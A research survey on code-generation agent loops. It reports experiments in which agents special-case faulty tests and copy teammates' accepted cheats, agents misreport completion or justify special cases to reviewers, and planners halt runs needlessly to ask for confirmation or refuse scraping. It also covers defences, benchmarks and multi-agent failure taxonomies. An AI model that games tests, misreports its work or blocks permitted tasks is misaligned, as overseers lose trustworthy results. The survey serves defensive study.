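Agents can also learn to cheat from earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one wrong expected answer. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, they could also open a record of their teammates' programs, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

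When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open models showed the same effect, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect may be weaker on ordinary tasks, because the cheat was the only example of a passing program in these experiments.

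Rejecting a cheat helped, but many later agents still cheated; a rejected program contains a working method for passing the tests. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a model reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those programs in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated.

This matters for any loop that runs the tests first and then has a reviewer look for special-casing. If the reviewer rejects a program and the orchestrator sends it back for repair, the next attempt starts from code known to pass the tests. The size of the effect in such a loop is unknown, because Vaid tested agents reading other agents' rejected work rather than one agent repairing its own. Removing the rejected program from the history, as a restart does, might help. Vaid recommends testing this but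 hasn't done so.

The wording of the task made a large difference even without an example. When the task said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when that sentence was left out, but those agents worked in teams, so the sentence wasn't the only difference between the groups. Many generators receive a similar sentence because it describes how the loop ends.

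Cheating also carried over to later tasks. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A loop that works through a list of tasks should therefore probably start a new agent for each one, as the "Ralph Wiggum" script does.

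### The distance between passing tests and being fit to merge

Code can pass its tests without special-casing them and still not be good enough to use. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure this. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, ask whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines held-out tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, including code style and the project's own conventions.

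For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blocking, and a program that fails them scores zero. Others concern things a careful programmer would infer. For example, a user might report a bug in one function when a related function has the same bug. Fixing only the reported function can pass a test based on the report, but the maintainer would want both fixed.

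When FrontierCode launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. In September, according to Kadam, the leading system on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the FrontierCode score is a weighted total of criteria rather than the share of programs fit to merge. The score also doesn't separate programs that failed a test from programs that passed the tests but failed on design. FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than everyday practice, since the reference solution differs from the original project's change in 80% of the tasks.

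The 97% score is itself a reason for doubt. The leading system failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 82, so the system must have passed at least 67 flawed tasks. It may have passed some by guessing unstated requirements correctly and others because it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

### Defences and their costs

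Researchers have measured several defences on impossible tasks. Others are only advice.

| Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tell the generator not to special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5's cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 1 (Ghosh) |
| Tell it that someone will review the work | From 22 of 60 to 6 for a human reviewer and 8 for an AI reviewer (Ghosh) |
| Let it stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% (Zhong and colleagues) |
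| Make the test files read-only | Prevents edits to the tests, but not special-casing (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Hide all the tests | Cheating fell to nearly zero, but so did some of the honest performance (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Allow only one submission | Cheating was 33% instead of 38%, and honest passes 80% instead of 83% (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Give less detail about each failure | None of these studies measured it separately |
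| Show some tests and hold others out for final acceptance | Advised by Vaid, but not tested as a defence |
| Have a separate model review the code | Caught 42–65% of cheats on large projects in 2025, and all 55 on small tasks in 2026 |

Instructions are easy to add, and Ghosh found no drop in honest passes. An explicit rule seems to work better than a warning about being watched. Ozer and Nti also tried a notice that a human auditor would review every change, which had no statistically significant effect. But explicit rules can fail too. Most of Vaid's agents broke theirs after seeing a cheat accepted.

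Giving the generator the option to stop suits a bounded loop because the orchestrator can end the run as blocked and name the suspect test. Someone then has to check that test, and the generator may give up on a task that was merely difficult. Zhong and colleagues found that the option reduced honest performance only slightly. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with OpenAI's models.

Making test files read-only also takes little effort and is worth doing. However, it would have prevented none of the 55 cheats that Ghosh found, because all of them were special cases in the program itself.

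Limiting feedback is harder to justify. In Zhong and colleagues' results, repeated submissions with feedback raised honest passes on ordinary tasks by three points and cheating on impossible tasks by five. If a cheat does as much harm as an honest pass does good, feedback does more good than harm unless more than about three in eight tasks are impossible. Vaguer messages might reduce special-casing, but they would also remove details the generator needs to repair its code.

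Review by a model has improved, at least on small tasks. In 2025, the reviewers sometimes accepted a plausible excuse. One task was to stop using outdated option names in Django, a Python web framework. Claude Opus 4.1 made the code prefer the old name, as the faulty test required, and the reviewer accepted its justification that this was for backward compatibility. Ghosh's reviewer, Sonnet 5.5, caught every dishonest pass and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. But it read solutions to short problems, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would review changes to a large project.

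Ghosh's reviewer did just as well when it read only the generator's final report, because the generator named its special case in all 55 reports. When they weren't asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 special cases. Before accepting a pass, an orchestrator should therefore ask the generator whether the program handles anything specially to pass the tests. Ozer and Nti's results suggest that other models would answer less reliably. No measurements support Macedo's advice to use a separate judge.

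Held-out tests are the most direct check for overfitting, and they would have exposed the lookup-table compiler at once. But someone has to write them, and a small set can miss many failures. A program that handles 90% of realistic inputs correctly has a 35% chance of passing ten independent held-out tests and a 4% chance of passing thirty.

Held-out tests also protect less if the loop keeps going after a program fails them. If the loop tries five such programs, the chance that at least one passes all thirty tests is nearly 20%, compared with 4% for a single program, even if the generator learns nothing from the failures. Running the held-out tests only once, on the program that passed the visible tests, avoids this, but the loop then gives up on some programs that another repair would have fixed.

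Held-out tests can still miss a special case added to pass a single wrong test. If the postage test has the wrong price for 5 kg, the program may return that price for 5 kg and the correct price for every other weight. A held-out test will catch this only if it checks 5 kg against the right price, and anyone who had written that test would probably have already noticed that the two tests conflict.

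## Failures of coordination, and whether separate agents help

Several defences against false accepts add another agent, such as a reviewer or an independent test writer. Each extra agent adds a handover, where instructions or test results can get lost and the two agents can disagree about whether the work is finished.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known list of these failures, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The team ran seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, including programming. Six experts studied the logs and built the categories from them. The team revised the definitions until people labelling the same logs separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled further logs and reached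 a kappa of 0.77 with the humans.

MAST has 14 failure modes. Five of them concern stopping, or the check that should come before it.

| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures | Example in a coding loop |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | On every attempt, the generator rewrites a date parser that already works |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | All the tests pass, but the generator carries on tidying the code |
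| Premature termination | 6.2% | The generator declares the job finished after writing two of three functions |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The evaluator checks that the program compiles and never runs it |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A reviewer confirms that the program handles empty lists, but it crashes on them |

These five modes account for just over half of the recorded failures. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all failures, not the chance that a run contains a given failure. By this count, agents missed the signal to stop twice as often as they stopped too early. An iteration cap limits how long an agent can keep running after it misses the signal, but it doesn't help when a loop ends with only two of three functions written.

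One of the systems, ChatDev, has agents that play the staff of a software company. When it wrote a chess game, its reviewers made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and missed faults that anyone playing the game would have found. Cemri and colleagues then tried two changes to how ChatDev stops. Originally, a junior agent could end a discussion before the agents had dealt with all the requirements. The first change rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end it and the reviewers had clearer instructions. This raised the share of correct programs from 25% to 34%. The second change replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a loop that ended only when the "chief technology officer" confirmed that the code satisfied every review, or when the loop reached a cap. With this change, 41% of the programs were correct.

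The percentages fit a set of 32 programs, so the changes made about three and five more programs correct. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already scored 90%, they added less than two percentage points. Better stopping rules seem to have helped, but most of the larger programs were still wrong.

MAST describes systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, as agents in most coding loops do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have private information and act for different people, and concludes that step repetition doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. That may be true of step repetition as MAST defines it, but in a coding loop, a new generator that hasn't seen the first attempt can easily write the same wrong program again.

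### Repetition in runs that succeed

A common failure mode isn't necessarily a good reason to stop a loop, because the same behaviour may be common in successful runs. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) checked this with MAST's labels in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Their agents investigated incidents in cloud software, tracing alerts back to the component that caused the problem, rather than writing programs.

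Jha and colleagues also say how often each of the 14 failure modes occurred in their own runs. Their percentages match MAST's to within rounding, so they almost certainly come from that study and shouldn't count as a second measurement. The comparison between failed and successful runs is new.

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
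| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Step repetition was a much weaker sign of failure than incorrect verification. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 59% to 71% of runs, whether they succeeded or failed. If half of all runs fail, a Gemini run with an incorrect verification has a more than 80% chance of having failed, while a run with step repetition has a 45% to 55% chance, close to the 50% rate for all runs.

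Part of the gap for incorrect verification follows from the definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and approves it has both verified incorrectly and failed the task. The failure labels are also uncertain. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, three extra models judged why runs had failed, and they could disagree on the detailed cause even with the same inputs and definitions.

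Repetition can still waste money. Jha and colleagues found that about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls repeated earlier ones. Most of these had already failed, and the agent resent them without correcting the arguments. They found no case in which an agent learned something new by fetching the same data again. In a coding loop, however, the generator has to rerun the tests after every edit, so a stagnation check should compare the results of steps rather than count how often they occur.

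These were single agents, which shows that most of MAST's stopping failures can occur without a team. As a remedy, Jha and colleagues took the stopping decision away from the model. Ordinary code keeps a list of components to investigate and ends the run when the list is empty or the budget has run out. If the model keeps changing its verdict on a component, the code marks that component as undecided after a set number of changes. With V components and k changes allowed for each, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to k × V. A coding loop could use the same rule for a model reviewer that keeps reversing its verdict on a requirement.

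They argue that this design eliminates the two categories behind more than two thirds of the failures. That seems too strong. The two-thirds figure comes from MAST's percentages, and code that controls the order of the steps can't correct a model that misjudges the evidence at one of those steps.

### Formal definitions of early, missing and late termination

Software can detect a stopping failure only if the failure is defined precisely. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents each run as a graph. The nodes are messages and periods of agent activity, and the arrows show which activity produced or used each message. R(t) is the work still unresolved at time t, and e∞ is the message that submits the final answer.

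- **Early termination:** e∞ exists, but some item in R(t) has no path leading to it.
- **Missing termination:** R(t) is empty, but e∞ has not appeared within a set time.
- **Deadlock:** R(t) is not empty, but no agent has been active for a set time.

Suppose three agents each write one function of a program. If one submits the program before the third function is finished, that is early termination. If all three functions are ready and no agent submits the program, that is missing termination. If the third agent is waiting for a message that never comes, the run is deadlocked.

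Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, add a definition of late termination, which they call a "termination miss". Let n be the step that gives the final answer and P the set of the agent's later steps. Termination is late if

|P| > 0 and continued(n, P)

where `continued` is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the agent went on reasoning or calling tools. An agent that reports a finished program and then starts to rename its variables meets this condition.

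Their definition of premature termination is

not goalMet(last output, end requirements)

and they define a step loop as two consecutive blocks of k steps in which the second repeats the first without progress. With k = 2, the blocks might be "edit line 40, run the tests" and then the same edit and the same failure again. In their system, a language model answers the yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues' conditions need only the graph.

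Both sets of definitions mislabel some endings of a bounded loop. If the last of five allowed attempts fails, Bi and colleagues' formula counts the run as premature termination because the output doesn't meet the requirements. The run should be labelled "exhausted", because it stopped at its cap as intended. Yang and colleagues' conditions miss false accepts. If the evaluator passes a wrong program and the orchestrator submits it, no work is left unresolved, so the graph shows no failure.

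Bi and colleagues tested their software on 303 runs in which they had planted a failure. The software included the right failure mode among its answers 42% to 46% of the time and found the exact step 28% to 35% of the time. A model that read the whole log identified the failure mode 18% to 21% of the time and the step 2% to 4% of the time. The improvement helps someone debugging a run afterwards, but the software is too unreliable to end a live loop. Its check for step loops was the slowest, at about 85 seconds per run, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blocks. A coding loop can do much the same job almost instantly by comparing file hashes and lists of failed tests.

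Yang and colleagues' software does intervene during the run. If an agent submits early, the software holds back the submission and returns it with a list of the unresolved work. They tested this on artificial tasks that agents without fixed roles had to split up, process and merge. On the simpler type of task, the average error fell in seven of eight settings. Each setting had only ten runs and the results varied widely, so some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance. In a single trial with 20 agents, the unassisted team produced nothing in 120 seconds. With the software, which caught four early terminations and one missing termination, the team gave a valid answer within 70 seconds.

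A code-generation loop with a fixed order of steps already has most of this protection, because its orchestrator returns success only after the evaluator has passed a program.

### Failures of planners, coders and executors

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) examines systems that are closer to such a loop. A planner breaks the request into steps, a code generator writes code for each step, and an executor runs it and returns the output or the error. The study tested three frameworks (TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen), each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed.

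Three of the researchers read the logs of the failed runs and sorted the causes by phase: planning, execution or the final response. The most common problem in the final phase was running out of rounds. In one run, the code failed because a column name in the data contained an extra space. The agent then tried to retrieve the whole row, got an empty table and kept failing until it reached the round limit. It struggled to use the results of its earlier checks to correct itself.

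The planner can also stop a run that the code generator could have finished. One task called for a linear analysis, but the planner added a step to ask the user whether a linear analysis was acceptable, and no user was there to answer. GPT-4o completed fewer runs than the smaller GPT-4o mini (46 of 102, compared with 54), partly because it often made a valid plan and then halted, either to ask for confirmation or because it wouldn't scrape a website. An orchestrator should record such a run as blocked and pass on the question, since a higher cap won't produce an answer.

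TaskWeaver completed nothing within two iterations, improved quickly between three and ten, and gained little after that. But one iteration may complete only one step of the plan, so these figures are of little use in deciding how many finished programs a loop should allow.

Lu and colleagues recommend a controller that diagnoses each failure, sends it to the planner or to a repair tool, and stops early if the same errors recur. They haven't tested it, and it would depend on correct diagnosis, which Bi and colleagues' results suggest is the hard part.

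### Three comparisons with a single model or agent

Counts of failures inside multi-agent systems can't show whether a single agent would have done better. Three studies compare single agents with multi-agent systems on the same kind of task.

In *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*, Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 recreate 12 open-source Java projects from written requirements. In the single-model version, GPT-5 wrote the code directly. In the one-pass version, a planning agent divided the work into 34 to 54 tasks on average and gave them to about six to eight specialised agents. The looping version added an assessment agent that compared the code with the requirements and sent any problems back to the planner, up to ten times. The results are averages over five repetitions, and the time and cost figures are calculated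 from the results for the four size groups.

| | Single model | One pass | Up to ten assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compile | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Intended behaviours that appear in the code | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| Similarity to the original code (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Average time | 21 minutes | 75 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average cost | $0.25 | $1.06 | $0.82 |

Dividing the work without checks produced code that was closer to the original than the single model's, but it compiled less often and covered fewer of the requirements, at four times the cost. The version with assessments did better than the single model on all three measures, at about three times the cost. On the smallest projects, however, the single model covered more of the intended behaviours (94%, compared with 86%).

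None of these measures shows that a program works. The original tests couldn't run on the new code because the names and interfaces differed, so models judged whether each behaviour appeared present. The assessment agent searched for missing requirements, which is close to what those judges measured. It ran no compiler or tests, and 60% of the classes still didn't compile. On the largest projects, the new code was about 1% as long as the original.

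Like the evaluator in Anthropic's sample code, the assessor also nearly always requested something more, so the loop rarely ended with its approval. The loop averaged 8.2 rounds on the smallest projects and the maximum of ten on the largest.

The difference between the one-pass and looping versions isn't due to assessment alone. Donato and colleagues built the looping version on ChatDev 2.0, which has its own prompts for each role. This probably explains why it did more rounds of work for less money.

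*SAFEdit* describes a tighter loop for small changes to existing code. A Planner agent lists the required changes, an Editor makes them and a Verifier runs the real tests. If a test fails, a script turns the log into a short report with the expected value, the actual value and a suggested action. The system solved 68.6% of 445 editing tasks, compared with 60.0% for a single agent that planned, edited and ran tests in one conversation. Both used GPT-4.1 and ran for at most three iterations.

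SAFEdit passed 51.2% of the tasks on the first try, and repairs added another 17.4 points. The single agent could also run the tests and try again, so the relevant gain is the 8.6 points between the two final scores. That gain may not come from separating the agents, because only SAFEdit had the script that rewrites test logs, and no experiment gave the same reports to the single agent. The 445 tasks also seem to be 89 tasks in five languages, which would make the effective sample smaller than 445.

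The paper's other comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4 working in a single pass, is weaker because the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Claude solved 64.8% of the original benchmark's 540 tasks, while SAFEdit was tested on the 500 that remained after its researchers removed 40 for problems such as broken or unstable tests. If Claude failed all 40, it solved 70% of the other 500, slightly more than SAFEdit.

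AgentCoder, the three-agent system from 2023, did worse in a later test. In *AdaCoder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran it on HumanEval with six open models from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families.

| Model | Direct answer | AgentCoder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 32.7% | 31.7% |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 43.7% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4% | 34.2% |
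| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.6% | 47.0% |

AgentCoder scored 8.3% lower on average, in relative terms, and used about 11 times as many tokens. The original AgentCoder paper had reported gains with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One likely reason for the difference is that AgentCoder relies on a model to write the tests. If that model is weak, its tests can reject a correct program, and the programmer agent then changes code that was already right.

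This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues report that a system called Self-Collaboration used example tests from the task descriptions and still scored 10.6% lower than direct answers. They also found that many repairs achieved nothing. Of the 1,859 repairs they examined from tasks that the four systems they tested never solved, 18% left the code unchanged, another 23% left the error message the same, and in 5% the model had emptied the function.

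Of the multi-agent systems, only INTERVENOR and MapCoder helped, with average gains of 19% and 39%. MapCoder used about 24 times the tokens of a direct answer, and its gain came mostly from starting again with new plans. Zhu and colleagues' own system, AdaCoder, uses fewer language-model agents. The model first answers directly, then one script runs the example tests and another fixes simple faults such as missing imports. A planning agent runs only if the program still fails. AdaCoder scored 28% higher than MapCoder on average and used about a twelfth of the tokens. All six models in the AgentCoder test are now old, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

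### Whether the budgets were equal

None of the three comparisons gives both sides the same budget. Donato and colleagues' looping system cost as much as three single-model runs, but they didn't compare it with the best of three such runs, chosen by a compiler. AgentCoder used enough tokens for a model to write about 11 direct answers, and the example tests could have been used to pick one. SAFEdit and its rival had the same cap on iterations, but SAFEdit makes at least three model calls per task, and five or six when it needs repairs. The SAFEdit paper estimates that the main overhead is one planning call but doesn't report token totals.

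### The arguments for and against separate agents

The main argument for a separate evaluator is that a model may favour its own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that decides for itself when to stop may therefore stop too early, which would be consistent with the false completion claims in agents' final reports.

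But a second agent that uses the same model may have the same bias. If the model favours its own work because the reasoning behind it is still in its context, a new conversation should help. If it favours a certain style of code, a new agent with the same model will favour that style too. Epoch AI's result doesn't show which explanation is correct. Macedo's advice to use a different model for the judge covers both cases.

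A reviewer that uses the same model as the generator can still be useful when it has a specific fault to look for. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every special case written to pass a faulty test, including those it had written itself. Finding these special cases is a much narrower task than judging whether a program is good enough to accept.

A separate agent can also write the tests without seeing the code, as in AgentCoder. This benefit requires only a separate context, so a single model can fill both roles.

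However, every handover can lose information. Donato and colleagues' agents passed summaries of their work to one another, and the summaries named between 84% and 91% of the files that had changed. Some summaries may have described a change without naming the file, so the real loss is probably smaller. Still, an agent that doesn't know about a changed file may write code that conflicts with it. A single agent has the full history, at least until it becomes too long.

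Another objection is that two agents using the same model and reading the same text may make the same mistakes. Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs and a reviewer, working alone, would pass 20%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of wrong programs get past both. If the reviewer misses every program that the tests miss, the figure stays at 10%, and the review uses more compute without catching any more wrong programs. If the reviewer misread the task in the same way as the generator, the figure is likely to be close to 10%.

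New information matters more than the number of agents. SAFEdit's Verifier could pass on test results, but the assessor in Donato and colleagues' study only read the code, so it could not reliably find a missing import.

A fair test of whether separate agents help would give one agent and several agents the same model, tests, feedback and number of tokens. Kadam's comparison of sampling with a reviewer agent comes closest, but its measures don't show whether a reviewer helps a loop produce more correct programs. A developer can check this on their own tasks by running the loop with a reviewer, then without one, using the reviewer's tokens for extra attempts, and comparing how many programs pass the held-out tests.
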